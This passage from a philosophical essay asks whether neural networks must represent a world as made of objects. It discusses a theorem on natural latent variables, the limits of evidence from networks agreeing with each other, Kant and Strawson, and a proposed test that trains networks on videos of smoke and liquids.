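In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem that makes part of this precise. Take two sets of observations, x₁ and x₂, such as two long series of tosses of the same bent coin. A hidden variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

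- Once we know the variable, x₁ gives no further information about x₂.
- We can work out the variable from x₁ alone, and also from x₂ alone.

The coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. Suppose one learner uses a variable λ that meets the first condition, and another uses a variable μ that meets the second, so that μ = g₁(x₁) = g₂(x₂). Given λ, the two series are independent, and so are g₁(x₁) and g₂(x₂). Since these two quantities are always equal, they can be independent only if they don't vary once λ is fixed. So λ determines μ. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the learners can translate between them. The published theorem also covers cases in which the conditions hold only approximately.

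This argument supports convergence, but it assumes that both learners already make the same predictions about the same observations, divided into the same parts. The theorems about what capable agents must contain also start from a world that someone has already divided up. The argument also doesn't show that trained networks use natural variables. In the networks trained on planetary orbits, the number of past positions a network received affected whether probes recovered the ellipse or the force better, which suggests that small differences matter.

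### Why agreement would not prove necessity

Even if every large network turned out to have a category of object, this would be weak evidence that anything that represents a world must have one. The networks we can examine have a lot in common. Most are transformers, their training data come from people, and their designers keep the methods that work. Agreement among them would be good evidence about what such networks tend to learn, but a claim of necessity also covers systems that nobody has built.

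Agreement between networks would also show only that their representations have a similar structure, which is possible without shared categories. Two networks can put the same items close together, or have variables that determine each other, even if one represents each zebra as a whole and the other represents it as a set of linked parts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation in such a case if its conditions hold, but Quine's alternatives can be translated into one another just as easily. To find out whether networks share the category of object, researchers would have to compare what each network infers when it represents something as an object, for example that it will move as a whole and persist while hidden.

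The two convergence hypotheses also differ from Kant's view in attributing agreement to the world or to the data it produces. Kant held that thinkers bring the categories to experience. Convergence among networks that start from random parameters would fit the hypotheses' explanation at least as well as Kant's. If the categories come from the world, a different world should produce different ones, so the categories would be contingent.

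Researchers could test whether representing a world requires objects by training networks on simulated worlds without lasting, bounded things, such as videos of smoke or of coloured liquids that constantly merge and divide. Suppose a network predicted these worlds well, including the parts out of view, and neither probes nor interventions revealed anything like a record of separate objects. That one network would be stronger evidence against the requirement than agreement among a thousand networks trained on photographs would be for it. A defender of Strawson could still reply that the network does not represent a world, because it never recognises a thing as one it has encountered before. To answer that, researchers would have to show that the network distinguishes how the smoke is from how it looks to the camera, for example by showing that it can predict what a second camera will record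 from the other side.
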